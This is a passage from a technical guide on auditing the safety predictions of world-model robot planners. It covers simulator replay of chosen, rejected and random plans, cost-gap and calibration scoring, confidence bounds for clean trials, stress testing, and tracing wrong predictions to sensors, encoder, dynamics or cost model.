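The replays also must not disturb the episode. Bolla ran 200 pairs of episodes, one with the extra simulations and one without, and always carried out the policy's default sequence. Only one pair differed in whether the episode was safe. However, exact restoration failed on two sets of tasks that use the PhysX engine, including ManiSkill, despite ManiSkill's built-in save functions. An auditor who wants to use ManiSkill should run both checks before collecting any data.

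#### Choosing which plans to replay

The chosen plan is the obvious one to replay because it determines the robot's next action. But the search tends to select plans whose prediction errors make them look safe, so the chosen plan is not typical.

Rejected plans show whether the planner turns down safe options. They are also needed to work out what share of dangerous plans it catches, which can't be calculated from accepted plans alone. Suppose an auditor replays 100 accepted plans and 4 lead to a violation. The planner missed 1% of the dangerous plans if it also rejected 396 that would have led to a violation, but half of them if it rejected only 4.

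It is best to take rejected plans from every round of the search. By the sixth round, most candidates are nearly identical, so a rejected plan may differ from the chosen one by only a slight turn of the wheels.

Random plans show how well the model predicts when plans have not been selected for low predicted cost. The auditor can draw them from the wide bell curve that the planner starts with, or choose every action independently. If the model predicts the outcomes of random plans well but those of chosen plans poorly, the search is probably selecting plans that the model gets wrong.

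A sample of each kind of plan is enough to start with. Replaying the chosen plan, 20 rejected plans and 20 random plans at 50 decisions takes 123,000 simulator steps, while replaying everything takes 45 million. The log should record how many plans each sample was drawn from. If the auditor replays 20 of 300 rejected plans, each one counts as 15 in an estimate of the total.

At most moments, the robot is far from any hazard and every plan is safe. Only 1,641 of Bolla's 46,202 decisions, or about 3.6%, had both safe and unsafe sequences to choose from. An auditor can learn more from the same computing time by replaying extra decisions near hazards, as long as the log records how often they were sampled.

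Replay can also show that the planner had no safe option. On one set of tasks, Bolla found that in 43% of the decisions where the policy's default sequence was unsafe, all 64 proposed sequences were unsafe. Better predictions could not have given the planner a safe sequence to choose in those cases. The robot needed a different kind of movement, such as lifting the arm out of the way.

### Differences that look like prediction errors

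The difference between predicted cost and true cost is only meaningful if both use the same units and cover the same steps. Several common settings cause a mismatch.

Discounting can make a planner's predicted total cost differ from the true total even when its model is perfect. SafeDreamer weights each step's cost 0.997 times as much as the previous step's. If a robot stays inside a hazard for all 15 steps of a plan, at a cost of 1 per step, the true total is 15, but a perfect model's discounted total would be 14.69. OSRP-Lag also ranks plans with an estimate that includes costs after the end of the plan, so the estimate would look too pessimistic beside a replay that stops at step 15. Comparing the undiscounted costs of individual steps avoids both problems.

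Action repeat can cause larger gaps. With flat costs, repeating an action for four simulator steps inside a hazard has a true cost of 4, but logging code that keeps only the last step's cost records 1. Action repeat also affects the scaling formula, because an episode has 1,000 simulator steps but only 250 decisions. A predicted total of 1 scales to 67 if L is 1,000, and to about 17 if L is 250, so with a limit of 25 the plan fails in the first case and passes in the second. The auditor should check in the code whether the planner counts simulator steps or decisions, and whether its cost model was trained on the cost of one simulator step or the sum over four.

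The predicted and recorded costs may also be offset by one step. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost after carrying out an action, whereas a planner's code might attach the predicted cost to the state before the action. If the two lists are misaligned, the comparison can miss a violation on the last step of a plan.

Randomness in both the simulator and the world model creates false gaps between what the planner predicted and what happened. In the Button task, the simulator lights up a new target after the robot presses the current one. If a replay starts with a different random seed, a different button may light up, and a press that was correct in the first run becomes a violation in the second. The saved state therefore has to include the state of the random number generator.

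SafeDreamer's world model also makes random draws when it predicts the future, so it can give the same plan a predicted cost of 0 on one run and 1 on the next. The log should keep the numbers the planner used for the plans it scored. For random plans and the final drawn sequence, the auditor has to run the model separately and should record the seed and the number of runs.

A gap between the true and predicted number of violations in a single replay may not be an error in the model. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of one unsafe step, and violations do occur in 30% of similar cases. Any one replay will still have either 0 or 1 violations, so the true number minus the predicted number will be either −0.3 or 0.7. Only a large number of replays can show whether the 30% was right.

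### A sample log record

The following record shows one decision by an OSRP planner with camera input, using invented numbers. Costs are flat, so each entry in a cost list counts the unsafe simulator steps during one action, from 0 to 4. The record includes one plan of each kind, while a full record would include every replayed plan. The planner score is the discounted, scaled cost that the planner compares with its limit. The clearance is the smallest distance to the edge of a hazard, and it is negative inside the hazard.

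```
{
  "checkpoint": "osrp_SafetyPointGoal1_seed0.ckpt",
  "episode": 3,
  "decision": 84,
  "settings": {
    "horizon": 15,
    "action_repeat": 4,
    "decisions_per_episode": 250,
    "discount": 0.997,
    "cost_limit": 2.0,
    "cost_rule": "flat, summed over each action"
  },
  "saved_files": {
    "simulator_state": "ep3_d84_sim.bin",
    "random_generator": "ep3_d84_rng.bin",
    "observation": "ep3_d84_obs.png",
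    "latent_state": "ep3_d84_latent.npy",
    "all_candidates": "ep3_d84_plans.npz"
  },
  "fallback_used": false,
  "replay_check_passed": true,
  "plans": [
    {
      "kind": "chosen",
      "predicted_costs": [0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001,
                          0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001,
                          0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001],
      "true_costs": [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 1, 0, 0],
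      "planner_score": 0.24,
      "within_limit": true,
      "smallest_clearance_m": -0.04,
      "cost_gap": 6.985
    },
    {
      "kind": "rejected",
      "search_round": 1,
      "sample": "20 of 300",
      "predicted_costs": [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0],
      "true_costs": [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0],
      "planner_score": 24.6,
      "within_limit": false,
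      "smallest_clearance_m": 0.06,
      "cost_gap": -1.5
    },
    {
      "kind": "random",
      "model_seed": 17,
      "predicted_costs": [0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002,
                          0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002,
                          0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002],
      "true_costs": [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0],
      "planner_score": 0.49,
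      "within_limit": true,
      "smallest_clearance_m": 0.85,
      "cost_gap": -0.03
    }
  ],
  "closed_loop_cost_next_60_steps": 0
}
```

The planner chose a plan that would have kept the robot in a hazard for seven simulator steps and rejected one that would have cleared the hazard by six centimetres. The robot never entered the hazard during the episode, because the planner changed course before the eleventh action. The episode's cost log would show only zeros for these 60 steps.

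## Scoring the comparison and deciding how many trials are enough

After the replays, the log has a predicted cost and a true cost for every plan the auditor ran. The most direct score is the average cost gap, where each gap is the true cost minus the predicted cost. This average shows whether the planner tends to be too optimistic, but it can hide a serious error. Suppose the planner predicts a cost of 0.1 for each of 100 plans. Ninety-nine of them have a true cost of 0, and one has a true cost of 10. The gaps are −0.1 for the 99 plans and 9.9 for the other one, so they average exactly zero. The auditor should also report the largest gaps.

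A planner mainly uses predicted cost to decide whether a plan is acceptable, so the auditor also needs to count how often that decision was wrong.

### Counting wrong decisions

Each replayed plan belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the planner judged it safe and whether it led to a violation. "Judged safe" means that the predicted cost was within the planner's limit. Here is an invented audit of 10,000 plans:

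| | Led to a violation | Stayed safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safe | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
| Judged unsafe | 304 | 96 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The planner classified 9,808 plans correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%. Of the 9,600 plans it classified as safe, 96 led to a violation, so the accepted-plan violation rate is 1%. But those 96 were among only 400 plans that led to a violation, so its missed-violation rate is 24%, even though the other two numbers look good.

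Accuracy is a poor measure here because violations are rare. A planner that judged every plan safe would be 96% accurate and would miss all 400 violations.

The accepted-plan violation rate has a different weakness because it depends on how dangerous the surroundings are. Suppose the same robot moves to a crowded room where 40% of plans lead to a violation. The planner still misses 24% of violations and still rejects 1% of safe plans. Out of 10,000 plans, it now accepts 960 that lead to a violation and 5,940 that don't, so the accepted-plan violation rate rises from 1% to 13.9%. The missed-violation rate is more likely to stay the same between rooms, although violations in a crowded room may also be harder to predict.

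An auditor who replays only a sample of plans has to weight the results. Suppose the auditor in the example can run only 400 replays and picks 200 of the 9,600 accepted plans and 200 of the 400 rejected ones. Two of the sampled accepted plans and 152 of the sampled rejected plans lead to a violation. Dividing 2 by 154 gives a missed-violation rate of 1.3%, which is far too low. Each accepted plan in the sample represents 48 plans and each rejected plan represents 2, so the weighted counts are 96 and 304, and the rate is 24% again.

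That 24% is still a rough estimate because it rests on two violations. A 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time) for 2 violations in 200 replays runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The missed-violation rate could therefore be from about 4% to 53%. Replaying more rejected plans would hardly narrow this range, because missed violations occur only in accepted plans.

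### Scoring predicted probabilities

Some planners predict the probability of a violation, while others, like SafeDreamer, predict a total cost. A predicted cost of 0.3 could mean a 30% chance of one unsafe step or a 3% chance of ten. To estimate the probability, the auditor can run the world model many times on the same plan and calculate the share of imagined futures that contain a violation.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

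Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for plan i, and yᵢ is 1 if the plan led to a violation and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model can lower its score both by telling dangerous plans from safe ones and by getting the probabilities right.

Expected calibration error measures only whether the probabilities are right. The auditor sorts the plans into bins with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of plans that led to a violation:

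ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average prediction in bin b − violation rate in bin b|

where n_b is the number of plans in bin b. Suppose a model gives 900 plans a 1% chance of a violation and 27 of them (3%) lead to one. It gives another 100 plans a 50% chance, and 40 of them lead to one. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.028. This looks small, but violations were three times as common as predicted in the first bin, which contains the plans that a planner would accept. It is worth publishing the individual bins as well as the total.

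The Brier score in this example is 0.052. A model that predicted the overall violation rate of 6.7% for every plan would score 0.063. Its calibration error would be zero, but a planner could not use its predictions to decide which plan to avoid.

A third score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating plan has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dividing every predicted probability by ten would not change the AUROC, but many dangerous plans would then fall below a fixed risk limit and be accepted.

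#### A calibration test on LIBERO

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, show how much ranking and calibration can differ. They trained a model to predict, from imagined latent states, whether a robot arm in LIBERO would collide with something. They then retrained it without its calibration loss, which penalises probabilities that don't match observed frequencies.

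| | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With calibration loss | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Without calibration loss | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The ranking barely changed, but the calibration error more than tripled. An error of 0.14 is large for this data because only about 12% of the examples were collisions. A model that always predicted 12% would have had a calibration error near zero.

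The study comes from a company, Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology. Its false-negative rates, another name for missed-violation rates, are hard to reconcile with its stated method. Zhong and colleagues say they compared all methods at a fixed recall of 0.90, meaning that each method catches 90% of collisions. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall, so every method should have a rate near 0.10, but the reported rates range from 0.14 for the full model to 0.88 for random guessing.

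Their explanation is that they chose each threshold on one set of examples and measured the rate on another. That could account for 0.14, but not easily for 0.88. A random score has to flag about 90% of all examples to catch 90% of the collisions in one set, so it should catch about 90% in the next set too. When they chose the threshold and measured the rate on the same examples, the full model's rate was 0.097, as expected. This problem doesn't undermine the calibration result, which doesn't depend on the threshold, but it makes their claim to have cut missed collisions from 0.21 to 0.14 less secure.

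Zhong and colleagues measured calibration on recorded examples. They also planned to test whether the actions the model ranks highest turn out better in practice, but had not done so. That test matters because a planner uses the model's rankings to choose its plans.

### Why chosen plans need their own score

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have a true cost of 1.0. Its prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the auditor replays random plans, the average cost gap is zero and the model looks unbiased.

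The planner, however, picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan's predicted cost averages about 0.5. Its true cost is still 1.0, so the average cost gap is about 0.5. With a cost limit of 0.6, the planner would find a plan that appears acceptable about 90% of the time, although the true costs of all 100 plans exceed the limit.

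This is known as the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a rule of thumb for its size when the plans are about equally good in reality:

expected optimism ≈ σ √(2 log N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, N is the number of plans and log is the natural logarithm. For the example this gives 0.6, a little above the more exact 0.5. The effect grows slowly with the number of plans. Searching 1,000 plans instead of 100 raises it from about 0.50 to 0.65, so halving the model's errors helps much more than searching fewer plans.

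Real errors are not independent. If the 100 plans are nearly identical, their errors will be too, and the planner has less to exploit. But errors can also concentrate on a few strange plans. For this case, Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove a bound in *Goodhart in the Planner* that equals σ√(N−1) when the planner picks a single plan. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted cost of one plan out of 100 could be almost 2.0 too low.

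*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan ranks first. Such an error can still be dangerous if the planner has a safety limit. If every predicted cost is 0.5 too low, plans up to 0.5 over the limit will pass.

#### What experiments have found

Lu and colleagues tested how much a planner's choices improve when its world model predicts more accurately. They took 128 candidate plans from the last round of a planner's search, ran all of them in the simulator, and had different versions of the world model choose among them. Further training reduced the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. On a task with a cube, the error fell by 23% and the model changed its choice in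 80% of cases. The new choice was better in 13% of cases and worse in 16%, with the rest tied.

The selection effect can be severe. Bakshi and Bose studied robots that plan with a reward function learned from human preferences. They ran every plan in the true simulator, so any failure came from the learned reward, not a world model. The reward functions agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out human or synthetic judgements, yet when the planner searched harder, the true return fell by up to 76%. In one test with human judgements, a robot arm opened a drawer in none of 20 runs, while the simple policy that the planner started from opened it in all 10 of its runs.

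These errors were in reward, but a planner that minimises a learned safety cost could fail in the same way, even if its model is well calibrated on held-out data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* constructs a case where the model is accurate and calibrated on separate test data, but none of the benefit it predicts for the chosen option is real. This happens because the optimiser moves to a region with little data, where the model is much less accurate.

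Search is not always the main source of optimism, though. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners' predicted and actual returns on a Point robot task. With 10-step plans, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19, whether it improved its plans by following gradients or by random sampling. With 30-step plans, the range was 2.41 to 2.56. The similarity across planners suggests that most of the optimism came from how the researchers trained the value estimate, which they deliberately biased upward.

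The random plans in the log help separate these causes. If random plans have an average gap of 0.4 and chosen plans have a gap of 0.9, the model is optimistic in general and the search adds another 0.5. Repeating the audit with a larger search also helps. Jia and colleagues found that when prediction errors are large, more search mostly lowers the predicted cost and does little to improve the real outcome.

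### What zero violations shows

Many safety tests end with no violations. That result limits how high the violation rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a violation, and the trials are independent. The probability that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the probability that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run of that length would be very unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

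(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 96 clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3.1%. A planner that causes a violation in one of every 33 runs on average would still have a better than 5% chance of passing the test. With 288 clean trials, the number *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports, the bound is about 1.0%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
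|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 288 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The values for 20 and 50 trials also appear in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Small robot experiments often have about that many trials, and if one records no violations, the true rate could still be one violation in every eight to eighteen runs.

If 288 trials are split evenly among three settings, the 1.0% bound applies to the average over the three. The bound for any one setting, with 96 trials, is still 3.1%, so a planner could be quite unsafe in one of them.

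If violations occur, the auditor can use a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same calculation to any number of violations. One violation in 96 trials raises the upper bound from 3.1% to about 4.8%.

Comparing two planners takes many more trials than testing one. According to *Physical AI*, an experiment needs about 356 independent trials per policy to reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 trials per planner. Starting both planners from the same set of states usually reduces this number, because some of the random variation then affects both equally.

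After each change to the planner, the auditor also needs new trials on layouts that played no part in the change. Suppose a planner has two violations in 96 layouts, its developers retrain it, and it then passes all 96. The 3.1% bound does not apply to this result, because the developers had a chance to fix the planner's behavior on those particular layouts.

#### Trials that are not independent

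The formula assumes independent trials, and audits can easily break this assumption. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement learning policies, satisfies it by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. But replayed plans from the same decision share a starting state, and decisions from the same episode share a layout. If the encoder misses one hazard, hundreds of plans could fail for the same reason.

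*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, has a similar problem because each job in a run starts from the state the previous jobs left behind. It recommends treating the run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs in some other way.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the size of the problem:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

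where n is the total number of plans, m is the number of plans per episode, and ρ is the correlation between plans from the same episode. Suppose the 9,600 accepted plans in the earlier example came from 96 episodes, with 100 plans in each and a correlation of 0.2. They would be worth only about 460 independent plans. The margin of error on the 1% violation rate would grow from about 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points.

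The auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by drawing whole episodes at random from the log, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the score varies. This fails when the log has no violations, because every resample also has none and the score appears to have no uncertainty. In that case, counting episodes and using the formula for zero violations is safer. If all 96 episodes are clean, the upper bound on the share of episodes with a violation is 3.1%, however many plans the auditor replayed in each one.

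The right unit to count also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that the sample size for claims about unseen objects is the number of objects, not the number of attempts. Similarly, a claim that a training method produces safe planners needs several separately trained models, because a thousand episodes with one checkpoint support a claim only about that checkpoint.

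### Searching for rare failures

Random testing takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) includes a simulated lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs. Estimating this rate by random sampling took 2 billion samples and 520 days of computing time.

The alternative is to look for failures on purpose. In the approach Stanford AI Lab describes, a search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise, the weather or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. It can look for any failure or the most likely one, or estimate how likely failure is overall. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook introduction to these methods. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical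 Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews the versions that work without access to the system's internals.

#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find near mid-air collisions with a prototype system for keeping aircraft apart. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem like this:

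maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t)  subject to  s_t ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance that the search program picks at each step, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. P is the probability of the whole sequence. A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the problem, with a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances.

The penalty keeps the search realistic. Suppose a robot's position sensor has errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, independent from one reading to the next. A single error of 20 centimetres among ten readings, with the other nine exact, could drive the robot into a hazard. So could ten errors of 2 centimetres in the same direction. The second sequence is about 1,300 times as likely as the first, so it is more useful for engineers to know about.

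For an audit of predicted safety, E should depend on the planner's prediction as well as on whether a violation occurred. The auditor can define E as the cases where the planner judged its plan safe but the replay led to a violation. Otherwise the search may concentrate on crashes that the planner correctly predicted but could not avoid.

Lee and Kochenderfer also describe a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not another. An auditor could use it to compare a planner before and after retraining, or a learned world model with the simulator's own physics.

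Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that if the search has found the most likely failure, no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each sequence of events that ends in failure, but not their total probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are almost as likely, the overall probability of failure is about 1%.

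#### Searching for prediction errors directly

The search can also target the world model. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for starting conditions in which a world model makes large prediction errors. They used PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, with 12,016 valid conditions. In runs of 64 tries, random search found an error above their threshold 10.9% of the time. A standard method that models which conditions look promising succeeded in 40.6% of runs. Their own method, which also changes one setting at a time around the worst conditions found so far, succeeded in 54.7%, though its lead over the standard method could be due to chance.

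A search for the worst errors tends to select conditions where chance made the error look larger than usual. Shi and colleagues therefore retested the worst conditions with new random seeds, and tested neighbouring conditions to see whether the problem extended beyond a single point. The errors stayed high in both tests. They also caution that a valid condition may be uncommon, so their results don't show how often a robot would encounter these errors.

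#### Importance sampling

To estimate how often failures happen, the auditor can use importance sampling. This means running dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, and then giving each one less weight. The estimate is:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it didn't, p(xᵢ) is the normal probability of the situation, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

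Suppose a robot starts one in every 1,000 episodes near a hazard. The auditor runs 1,000 trials and starts half of them near a hazard. Fifty of those 500 trials have a violation, and none of the other 500 do. Each trial that starts near a hazard has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated violation rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.01%. If the auditor had run 1,000 episodes with hazards at their usual rate, there would have been only about a 10% chance of seeing a violation.

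This estimate is reliable only if the auditor guessed correctly where the danger is. The ordinary starts have a weight of about 2 each, so one violation among them would have added 0.2 percentage points, twenty times the whole estimate. 500 ordinary trials without a violation can only rule out rates above about 0.6%. Some methods reduce the guesswork by learning q during the trials. One of them, the cross-entropy method, works much like SafeDreamer's search for plans, except that it keeps the disturbances that bring the robot closest to a failure.

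Directed search is much better at finding problems than at showing there are none. If random trials find no violations, the auditor can calculate an upper bound on the violation rate. A directed search that finds none usually gives no such bound, because it may have looked in the wrong places. Stanford AI Lab lists how sure we can be of a system's safety after such a search as an open question. An audit therefore needs both random trials and a directed search, with separate results for each. The random trials may include a few on a real robot, which *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines with many simulated ones.

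### Reporting success and stalling beside safety

A violation rate means little without a success rate, as SafeDreamer showed in the maze, where it had few violations. In another example, Zhong and colleagues ran each version of their system on LIBERO for 600 episodes, some of them with a shield, a fixed check that blocks unsafe actions whatever the learned model predicts. "Fallback" is how often the shield rejected every option and the robot had to stop, back up or ask for help.

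| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Random choice with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Learned ranking with shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Choosing actions at random is a bad way to control the system, since it finished less than a third of its tasks and got stuck in more than a fifth of episodes. Its collision rate was two points lower than the learned ranking's, but that difference could be chance, and only the random choices had the shield.

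Used on its own, the shield cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the robot got stuck more often, which an auditor who looked only at the collision column would miss.

Kim and colleagues use a simpler format that makes stalling hard to overlook. They count every episode as a success, an unsafe episode or a safe failure, in which the robot commits no violation but doesn't finish the task. The three shares add up to 100%, so when a planner's unsafe share falls, the auditor can see whether successes or safe failures rose.

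Sometimes one planner is safer and another finishes more tasks. If planner A succeeds in 60% of episodes with violations in 2%, and planner B succeeds in 80% with violations in 4%, the difference may only reflect how strictly the developers set the cost limit. The auditor can run both planners at several limits and compare their violation rates at the same success rate. If planner B, with a stricter limit, also succeeds in 60% of episodes but has violations in only 1%, it is the better planner at that success rate.

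## Finding which part of the system caused a wrong prediction

A high missed-violation rate shows that a planner accepts dangerous plans, but not which part of it needs repair. The camera may not have captured the hazard, or the cost model may have scored a correct prediction wrongly, and fixing one of these faults won't fix the other.

Logs of ordinary episodes can't show which part of the system caused a wrong prediction, however many the auditor collects. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's loss, relative to the best possible agent, into the part caused by its decision rule, which would remain even with a perfect world model, and the part caused by errors in the world model. The paper proves that very different splits can produce identical logs, because the logs never show what would have happened after actions the agent didn't take. An auditor with a simulator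 can try those actions. The auditor can also replace one part of the planner with a perfect substitute, such as the simulator's own physics, and check whether the prediction improves.

### Six possible causes

The table follows the wheeled robot and its wet patch from the camera image to the wheels' motion. The dynamics model is the part of the world model that predicts the next latent state.

| Cause | Example | Test in a simulator |
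|---|---|---|
| The sensors did not show the hazard | A shelf hides the patch from the camera | Add a sensor or camera angle that shows the patch, and predict again |
| The latent state dropped the hazard | The patch is in the image, but the encoder leaves it out | Try to read the patch's position from the image, then from the latent state |
| The dynamics model predicted the wrong future | The model imagines a tighter turn than the robot can make | Apply the cost model to encodings of the true future |
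| The cost model misread a correct future | The imagined path crosses the patch, but the predicted cost is 0 | Apply the simulator's rule to the imagined states |
| The written rule omitted the harm | A wheel gets wet, but the rule checks only the robot's centre | Apply a stricter rule to the same replay |
| Execution differed from the plan | The brakes act a tenth of a second late | Compare the planned actions with the actions applied |

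One early error can make every later part of the system look wrong. If the encoder omits the patch, the dynamics model predicts a dry path and the cost model returns 0, even though both worked correctly on the input they received. Wang and colleagues therefore assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information became wrong, and treat the later errors as consequences.

Execution errors are easy to confuse with dynamics errors because both can leave the robot in the same final position. If the robot overshoots because the braking command arrived late, the error is in execution, but if the command arrived on time and the robot slid further than predicted, the error is in the dynamics model. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a log of the actions that reached the motors. The log matters even more if a shield can replace the planner's action, because the outcome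 may then result from an action the planner never chose.

### Unspecified hazards and underestimated ones

Wang and colleagues distinguish a specification error, where the costs and constraints omit the hazard, from cost underestimation, where they include it but the model's predictions make it look smaller than it is.

If a wheel gets wet while the robot's centre stays outside the patch, and the cost rule assigns a cost of 0, the rule has a specification error. The predicted and recorded costs match, so comparing them won't reveal the error, and more training data would only make the model better at predicting 0. If the centre crosses the patch and the planner predicted 0, the planner underestimated the cost, and rewriting the rule would not fix that.

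A rule can also cover the right hazard but add up its costs in the wrong way, for example by limiting the average cost of a hazard that the robot should never enter. If the planner predicted the risk correctly and the limit allowed it, the limit was wrong.

The learned parts cannot reveal a specification error, since they all learned from the same rule. The auditor can write another rule that tracks the harm more closely, such as one that checks each wheel, and run it on the saved replays. Plans that pass the old rule but fail the new one are worth examining. This method finds only harms that somebody thought to check for.

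### Replacing the imagined future with the true one

To test the dynamics model, the auditor restores the simulator, runs the plan, and encodes the resulting camera images. The cost model then scores these latent states instead of the ones the dynamics model predicted. If the predicted cost becomes accurate, the cost model can detect the violation from the encoded camera images, and the error came from an earlier step.

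Jia and colleagues ran this test on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner's cost function measured the distance between the predicted outcome and an image of the goal. It separated successful plans from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to true outcomes, but 0.54, close to guessing, when applied to predicted outcomes. The fault was therefore in the predictions, not the cost function.

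The test also works on a single decision. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, examined failures of LeWorldModel, a world model that plans from camera images, on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In one case, the planner preferred a plan that failed, with a predicted cost of 2.87, to one that worked, with a predicted cost of 55.00. Encoding the true outcomes gave costs of 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for the alternative. This ranked the plans correctly, so the error came from prediction. In another case, the chosen plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, while an alternative brought it within 1.49 cm. Even with the true outcomes encoded, the failed plan had a lower cost (207.37) than the successful one (345.24), so a perfect dynamics model would not have helped.

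Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found the same contrast between whole tasks. They scored 300 plans from each of 64 starting states and measured the correlation between LeWorldModel's costs and the physical ranking of the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing predicted outcomes with true ones raised the correlation from 0.464 to 0.975 on a task with a jointed arm and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT. On a cube task, it stayed near zero with both predicted and true outcomes for all five world models they tried.

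They also found that the largest prediction error is not always the one to fix. For K plans from the same start, let pⱼ be the predicted final latent state of plan j, zⱼ the encoding of the true final state, and p̄ and z̄ their averages. The total error splits exactly in two:

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² measures the error in the average outcome, and the sum after it measures errors in how the plans differ from one another. The error in the average was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans improved the ranking more than correcting only the average, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the average worked better on two tasks, so neither correction is always best.

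Another check takes less work because it needs no replay. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces when the next image arrives. A large difference is a warning sign, as is disagreement among several world models. But if the encoder fails to represent a hazard in any of the images, neither latent state contains it, and the difference can stay small.

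### Replacing the learned cost with the simulator's rule

To test the cost model, the auditor applies the simulator's violation rule to the imagined future. This is easy when the world model predicts physical quantities. In *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026), the world model predicts a simulated walker's height and speed, so the same violation check works on real and imagined steps.

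A latent state doesn't explicitly list physical quantities such as height or speed, so the auditor needs a probe to read the positions of the robot and the hazard from it. The auditor can measure the probe's own errors by testing it on encodings of real states, for which the simulator records the true positions. A probe that is usually accurate to within 2 cm can identify a path through the middle of a hazard but not one that clips the edge.

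A swap should change only one part of the system and keep everything else the same, including the random numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that fitting an extra model had used up random numbers, which changed the starting point of the policy they trained next. They fixed this by giving the extra model its own random stream. After that, in all 30 pairs, the run in which the system chose a model automatically exactly matched the run in which they forced the same choice.

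### Planning with true dynamics

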